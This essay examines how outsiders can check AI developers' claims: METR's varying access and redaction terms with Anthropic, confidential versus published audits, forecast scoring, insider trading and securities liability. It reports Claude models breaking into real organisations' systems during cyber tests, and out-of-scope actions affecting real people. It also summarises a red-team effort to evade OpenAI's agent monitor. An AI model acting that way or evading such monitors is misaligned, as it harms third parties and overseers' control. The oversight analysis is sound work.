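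Voluntary pledges go further in principle but are vague. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The word "partner" suggests each company will pick its own auditor or evaluator. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and that the call sets no deadlines.

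The European Union has the most specific rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. They may skip this if a model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching for one. The developer still chooses the evaluator and makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies.

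The Act itself lets the European Commission go further and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the information a developer has provided is not enough or there are signs of a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. The developer then has no say in who checks its work and cannot dismiss a checker whose findings it dislikes. But this power is meant for particular cases, while the Gujarat reform assigned an auditor to every plant in the scheme, whether or not anyone suspected it of breaking the limits.

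## What the checker may see and publish

Even an evaluator that the developer cannot dismiss is limited by what it may see and publish. The engineers in Gujarat could sample the smoke themselves, but an outsider who wants to know how fast an AI company's research is moving has to ask the company for its records, and the company usually sets conditions on their use.

### Four separate powers

A developer can let an evaluator choose what to examine, see the raw evidence, publish its conclusions without the developer's consent, and publish the evidence behind them. It can also grant only some of these powers, and a check can fail if any one is missing.

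METR's November assessment of Anthropic was going to cover how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason. But a company that can remove questions from an assessment can remove those it expects to answer badly, without making anything the evaluator publishes false.

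An evaluator that sees only the company's summary will repeat any mistakes in it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A reviewer working only from the July account would have missed the fourth incident, even though nobody had lied about it.

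If the company can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it was willing to release. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. Readers then see five favourable reviews and two critical ones, which is a biased sample even if every review is honest. Rating shopping produces the same bias. METR's pilot study of four developers in early 2026 had a similar weakness, because METR let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. A fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR found and left without the public knowing.

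If an evaluator can publish its verdict but not its evidence, readers cannot find its mistakes. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. An economist who expects a shortage of computing power to slow research cannot see how METR dealt with that possibility.

### How METR's terms with Anthropic have varied

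METR has reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly since October 2025, on terms that varied a good deal. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could edit the draft, although METR approved the final text. The table compares that evaluation with three others from 2026.

| Work by METR | What METR could see | What the company could do before publication |
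|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four developers, February–March | Their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information | Withdraw silently, or redact its own non-public information, but not block the final report |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days' use of the model | Review and edit the summary |
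| Review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, October | Only the internal version of the Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The terms did not improve steadily. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had accepted a report it could not block, but it could veto the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced closer access for evaluators on 15 October, and say they expect different terms in future.

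Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method after hearing from the company, but kept all its conclusions. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had seen far more by then, so there was more to remove, and the change doesn't show that the company had become more secretive.

A veto can influence a review without being used if the reviewers soften their findings in advance. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to contest in the pilot study. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", though a careful editor might have cut such claims anyway. In November METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its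 future access.

Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say outside their official reports. Under the rules that METR (2026) described in February, staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. The rules even warn against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because this reveals by elimination what it does have. These precautions are sensible, and companies would probably share much less without them. But if a developer made a misleading public statement, the outsiders who knew enough to correct it might be bound by confidentiality.

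### What Anthropic removed in November

METR saw detailed measurements of several stages of training, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Its published table of important evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, none of which it could describe. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

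Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason but did not endorse it. The reason was that the details could help rivals go faster. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another equally honest team could have reached a different estimate from the same records.

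Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A competitor that learned which training stages AI had sped up most would know where to invest. Anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast has reason to see that as a harm to the public as well as to Anthropic. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company alone decided what to redact. Nobody outside it can check whether each redacted item would have helped a rival.

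The redactions also weakened the case for a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, namely that its August Risk Report had probably made the acceleration seem smaller than it was. METR could still publish the finding, but a sceptic can more easily dismiss it. Anthropic did not take advantage of this, since its responsible scaling officer accepted many of METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the assessment could not have happened without them.

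### Whether to publish evidence or audit in private

Ajeya Cotra complains that developers' safety claims are too vague to audit, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. She therefore wants outsiders to focus less on verifying companies' claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do. They would form their own hypotheses about the danger, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they could.

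In one exercise, for example, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR reports that they discovered several new vulnerabilities. A list of ways to get past the system is much harder to dispute than a finding on whether the monitoring is "adequate", because an auditor could argue about that word indefinitely.

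Cotra thinks publication would help developers learn from one another. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, and past attempts have struggled. Researchers at one company instead read what the others publish, which often isn't detailed enough for them to copy a safety technique. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else but gain much less from faster progress than the companies' employees do. And it would expose bad evaluators. When evaluators publish only their verdicts, a lenient evaluator looks much the same as a rigorous one, which helps a developer that wants leniency.

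*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, instead proposes that auditors get deep, confidential access under secure conditions and tell the public what they concluded. It argues that public disclosure alone is not enough, because many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. The exercise at OpenAI supports this argument too, since a complete public account of how to evade the monitoring would have helped an attacker, and possibly a misbehaving AI agent, until OpenAI had fixed the flaws.

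Investors accept something similar when they read a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the company's invoices. But accounting rules define what counts as profit, and investors can sometimes sue an auditor that approves false accounts. AI evaluators have no comparably settled rules. Cotra argues that the industry cannot write good ones until outsiders understand the risks and what developers are doing about them. If she is right, confidential audits will become more trustworthy after evaluators have published a lot of evidence, and relying on such audits too early could delay the standards they need.

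Her approach works better for some subjects than for others. If a company publishes how it monitors its agents and a rival copies the method, everybody is probably safer. But detailed evidence about how quickly training methods are improving may also reveal which methods work, so the case for secrecy is strongest for research acceleration. Unfortunately, expert judgement on acceleration also varies widely, and it is the subject on which readers most need to see the data.

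Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explained its methods but left out the prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. A reader of the November assessment is much less able to interpret its findings.

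### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is for an evaluator to disclose which conclusions depend on removed material, as METR did in November. In the earlier pilot study, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. With that disclosure, readers know the public evidence is incomplete, but they still don't know what the missing evidence would have shown. An evaluator could also publish two estimates, one based only on public evidence and one based on everything it saw. The difference would show how far the secret evidence moved the estimate, and in which direction. A company might object, though, if the estimate itself were sensitive.

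Evaluators can also compare a company's private report with its public one, and METR has had the material to do this several times. It received redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It again received material missing from the public version when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). The comparison was most valuable for the August Risk Report, where it showed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that its research had not yet doubled in speed.

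This remedy takes fairly little work, and a company has little reason to object on secrecy grounds if the evaluator reports only that the public version sounds more confident than the private one. But it only tests whether the public report accurately reflects the private one, and both could rest on the same poor survey. The evaluator also has to make the comparison part of its job. In its updated review of the February Risk Report, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence it had relied on.

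Comparing versions over time is also useful, because a company may revise a report after a reviewer criticises it. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of the February report beside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original. Without the original review, Anthropic's later corrections might have hidden how weak its first argument was.

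A second evaluator with the same access would address the problem of judgement more directly. If two teams read the same secret records separately and reached similar estimates, readers would have less reason to worry that the result depended on one team's opinions. METR took a small step in this direction in November. One of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The colleague still belonged to the same organisation, which had the same need for future access.

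The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 came closer to a real second opinion. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute ran the tests itself, so it didn't need Anthropic's permission to see what happened. In October 2026 it published an investigation on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so readers could compare the two accounts. An evaluator can't create its own evidence this way about a company's internal research. Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks, but it would need to show the same records to at least two evaluators to provide this kind of check.

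A legislature could obtain evidence without permission. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. Members of Congress would then see the evidence, although they would need expert help to interpret it and might have to keep it secret too.

Delayed publication is a compromise between secrecy and openness. The US Federal Reserve releases its staff's economic forecasts about five years after they are made, which lets researchers study them once they can no longer move markets. Evaluators have also published some findings about AI companies after a delay. METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI's monitoring appeared on 22 October but described the system as it stood on or before 21 July. By the time it came out, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, though METR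 had not verified this.

Secrets about training methods probably lose their value within a few years at most, so redacted evidence could be released on a fixed date. Outsiders could then check the evaluator's judgement, and an evaluator that expected this would have a reason to be careful now. But a delay is harmful when the evidence concerns a fast-moving danger. If AI progress has doubled in speed, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year used to, and the public might see the evidence for a warning too late to act on it.

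## Scoring forecasts and making errors costly

Outsiders can write down a developer's predictions and compare them with what happens, without access to the developer's records or anyone's permission. Doing this over several years can also show whether the developer's errors keep favoring its interests, which a single review cannot.

A forecast needs a date and a rule for settling it before anyone can score it. The rule is vulnerable if the forecaster controls the information that settles the question. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April, so the question could not be settled. It probably had other reasons for the change, but a company can use such changes to prevent forecasts about itself from being scored.

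A track record also needs enough cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance to events whose true probability is 70 per cent. On average, it takes about 20 settled questions for the results to favour 70 per cent over 90 per cent by odds of 20 to 1. A forecasting tournament can supply that many in weeks. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, scored 173 AI systems on 297 questions about events between January and May.

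### Why track records fail for rare disasters

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent. The first gives a year without a catastrophe a 99 per cent chance and the second gives it a 97 per cent chance, so each such year multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 99/97, or about 1.02. If the odds start even, they are only 1.2 to 1 after ten years without a catastrophe, and they take about 147 years to reach 20 to 1.

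Even that is optimistic. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, there is a 23 per cent chance of getting through 147 years without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but developers release new models every few months.

A proper scoring rule still favours honesty here, but by a trivial amount. A developer that believes the risk is 3 per cent and publishes 1 per cent adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to its expected Brier score, which almost any commercial benefit would outweigh.

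### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Calibration has another weakness, and scoring more cases does not fix it. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration in the long run. Marinovic and colleagues explain that the forecaster does this by choosing forecasts at random in a suitably complicated way.

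The randomness is essential. If it always rained when the forecast was below 50 per cent and never rained otherwise, any forecaster with a predictable method would fail the test. A random choice prevents the weather from following the forecast in this way.

In one version of the trick, the forecaster announces only multiples of 10 per cent and keeps a record for each. Suppose it has rained on more than 40 per cent of the days when the forecaster said 40, and on fewer than 50 per cent of the days when the forecaster said 50. The forecaster picks one of those two numbers at random. If it rains, saying 50 improves the record for 50, while saying 40 worsens the record for 40. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. If the forecaster chooses the right odds between the two numbers, the improvement and the damage nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. Unless some number already has a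 perfect record, the forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbours, because it can't rain too rarely on days with a forecast of 0 per cent or too often on days with a forecast of 100. Using steps smaller than 10 per cent brings the result closer to perfect calibration.

Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts, as long as the test reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Marinovic and colleagues list several conditions that make a meaningful test possible again. The tester can rule out some ways nature might behave, or start with beliefs about which ways are likely. Fortnow and Vohra showed that it can also help to accept only forecasts that a simple enough procedure could generate.

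Comparing forecasters on the same questions with a proper scoring rule is easier in practice, and it also reveals when forecasters are calibrated only because they always state the average. If it rains on half of all days, saying 50 per cent every day gets a Brier score of 0.25, while correctly sorting the days into those with a 90 per cent chance of rain and those with a 10 per cent chance gets 0.09 (lower is better).

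### Replacing a distant risk with near-term claims

Since nobody can wait 147 years to check a risk estimate, a developer could publish forecasts of the nearer events that the estimate depends on. It might predict whether a model will reach a certain capability by a certain date, or how many incidents of some kind will occur in the next year.

To turn the earlier disagreement into one about incident counts, suppose both forecasters think a catastrophe would start with an AI agent breaking into an outside company's systems without authorisation. They agree that each such incident has a 0.25 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe. The first forecaster expects 4 incidents a year, which gives a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, and the second expects 12, which gives about 3 per cent. If incidents happen independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. The odds in favour of the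 first forecaster after a year with n incidents are e⁸/3ⁿ, where e⁸ is about 2,981.

| Incidents in the year | What the count favours |
|---|---|
| 4 | A risk of 1 per cent, by 37 to 1 |
| 7 | A risk of 1 per cent, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 8 | A risk of 3 per cent, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 12 | A risk of 3 per cent, by 178 to 1 |

One year can now provide more evidence than 147 quiet years did. But counting incidents tests only one of the two parts of each estimate. If the forecasters disagreed about the 0.25 per cent, counting ordinary incidents would not settle the disagreement. Incidents that share a cause also come in clusters, which makes odds like 178 to 1 far too confident. The count also includes only the incidents that somebody finds. Anthropic's first search missed one of its models' break-ins, and a developer that searched less carefully would look safer.

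The long-term views must also disagree about the near-term claims. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

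Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about whether the benchmarks matter. A developer that wanted its risk estimate to be testable would therefore have to publish the reasoning that connects the estimate to the near-term claims, as in the example above, and not just add a few predictions that are easy to score.

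### How prizes can distort forecasts again

Rewarding accuracy to offset a forecaster's other interests can encourage exaggeration if the prize is winner-take-all, as in the contest model described earlier. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* finds the same problem in tournaments that ask for probabilities.

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and the one with the best score wins $1,000. If everybody reports 70, they share the prize and get $10 each. A forecaster who reports 71 instead has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole $1,000. Others will then go higher. Once nearly everybody is reporting 100 per cent, someone who reports zero has a 30 per cent chance of winning alone.

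Competitors who can choose their questions can also improve their scores by skipping the uncertain ones. If a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16, answering any question with a true probability between 20 and 80 per cent will on average make it worse, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. Those are often the questions other people most need help with. Forecasters also have a reason to keep useful information to themselves.

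Sempere suggests requiring everyone to answer every question and awarding prizes by a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Forecasters then gain by raising their expected score, so an honest report is close to the best strategy. But in the example, if tickets are proportional to 1 minus the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects 0.79 of the maximum and one who reports 100 per cent expects 0.70. The reward for honesty is therefore small, and the reward for hours of work that might improve the forecast is even smaller. If the organisers give disproportionately more tickets for better scores, forecasters again have an incentive to gamble. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat went to half of the auditors, so no auditor had to gamble on coming first.

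### How well independent forecasters have predicted AI

People with no stake in AI companies have often underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

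These four misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because one mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all of them. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that assumed no change. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat a formula that extended existing trends.

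More recent forecasts have also lagged behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

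Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Many users do not update their forecasts continuously, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. After the proof, the market price for a resolution of P versus NP, another famous mathematical problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks traders overreacted, but also that 5 per cent had been too low.

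None of these forecasters gained from underestimating AI, so their misses look like honest errors. Because independent forecasts can be too low, a developer with a higher forecast may simply be better informed. Both forecasts should be scored against the outcome.

Market prices are difficult to beat. ForecastBench is a continuing test that gives forecasters, many of them AI systems, the current price on questions that prediction markets are trading. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 did worse than the price they had been given. None reliably did better once the number of forecasters tested is taken into account. A forecaster could therefore get a respectable score by copying the price. Sempere describes the same problem on Metaculus, where a new user who copied the median forecast on every question could reach the top 100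 within a few months.

Some important questions have no agreed measurement. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a vote of its own members to settle whether artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that a majority will say yes before 2100 and, if so, expects it to happen in 2050. The vote gives the question a clear rule, but it means the experts are forecasting opinion. The voters may have interests too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 57 of the 277 experts who answered an earlier survey were industry professionals.

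### Traders with inside knowledge

A prediction market can reveal what a company's employees know, because an employee who doesn't believe the official forecast can profit by betting against it. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest markets, have courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a "signal".

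In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using confidential search data to win $1.2 million on Polymarket. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026), he bet that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person on Google in 2025, when market odds put the chance of this near zero. Earlier in the year, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 positions around OpenAI events as suspicious, based on signs such as account age and bet size, though these signs don't prove insider trading.

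An informed bet moves the price towards the truth, which helps people who only read the forecast. But the bettor's profit comes from traders without inside knowledge, and if they keep losing they will leave, which makes the market less useful on every other question. An employee who can influence the outcome causes a worse problem, because someone who had bet that a model would not come out by June could profit by delaying it.

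An employee's bet against the company's published forecast would be excellent evidence that the forecast was distorted. But companies have good reasons to forbid such bets, and an employee who makes one will try to hide it.

### False statements and protected forecasts

Legal liability can penalize a false forecast much more heavily than a poor Brier score does. Under the general US rule against securities fraud, investors who sue over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless. The rule is stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files to sell shares to the public. The company is liable for any important false statement of fact in it, even if the error was honest. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

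Under a 1995 law, investors cannot successfully sue a public company over a forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect even a forecast the company did not believe, so the law sometimes permits distortion in the sense used here. The protection does not cover initial public offerings.

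In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the speaker does not sincerely hold it or misleads investors by leaving out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that told investors it believed a model was safe, but had skipped its usual tests, might be in a similar position.

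American authorities have already acted against some exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims that the SEC said were false. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. These cases concerned what a product was doing at the time, which investigators could check. A sincere but wildly optimistic prediction about next year's model would be much harder to punish.

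### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Until then, its private share sales were subject to the law against fraud but not to the stricter rule for registration statements. Once the registration takes effect, people who buy the shares will be able to sue over important factual errors in the statement without proving intent. The 1995 law will protect forecasts Anthropic makes after the offering, so the company will face its heaviest liability for what it says in the offering.

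Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic’s filing says little about risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing’s warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

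That warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Shareholders sue companies for leaving out a risk that later hurts them, but hardly ever for listing one that never materializes. A company therefore has good reason to mention a danger, but not to say how likely it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Anthropic could be using the warning to protect itself from lawsuits and the tone to reassure buyers of its shares.

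Anthropic later admitted in the amended filing that it had met its own threshold. That admission was more informative because investors who sued could check it against the company's internal records. A court can order a company to hand over documents that it would never show an evaluator.

### Whether liability makes forecasts more accurate

Many public companies publish forecasts of their own profits, known as earnings guidance. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) studied how the risk of lawsuits affects these forecasts by comparing companies in the United States with companies in Canada, where shareholders were much less likely to sue. The Canadian companies issued more forecasts, and their forecasts were more precise and looked further ahead. American managers were more likely to issue forecasts when profits were falling, presumably because an early warning makes a lawsuit less likely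 or less costly.

The two countries differ in other ways, but changes within the United States partly support the result. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and pharmaceutical companies issued more forecasts after the 1995 law protected them. But Houston and colleagues (2019) studied several court decisions that made lawsuits easier or harder, and found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit fell. The findings may be compatible, since fear of a lawsuit can discourage optimistic forecasts and encourage companies to disclose bad news early.

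Companies are also often vaguer about bad news than good news. Skinner found in 1994 that they tended to give numbers when they announced good news about their profits and to describe bad news in words. A developer that follows the same pattern will publish exact benchmark scores but describe its risks in words such as "low".

This evidence shows that liability changes what companies choose to forecast and suggests that it makes forecasts vaguer, but it gives much less support to the idea that liability makes them more accurate. Rogers and Stocken (2005) found that managers' forecasts were more biased in the direction of their incentives when misrepresentation was harder for investors to detect. Earnings guidance is comparatively easy to check, because the company announces its actual profit within months and the yearly figure is audited. An estimate of catastrophic risk has no such figure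 to check it against, so a developer that fears lawsuits can protect itself most easily by giving no number. Liability would do more good if developers also had to publish dated claims that others could judge true or false, because they could not then avoid liability by being vague.
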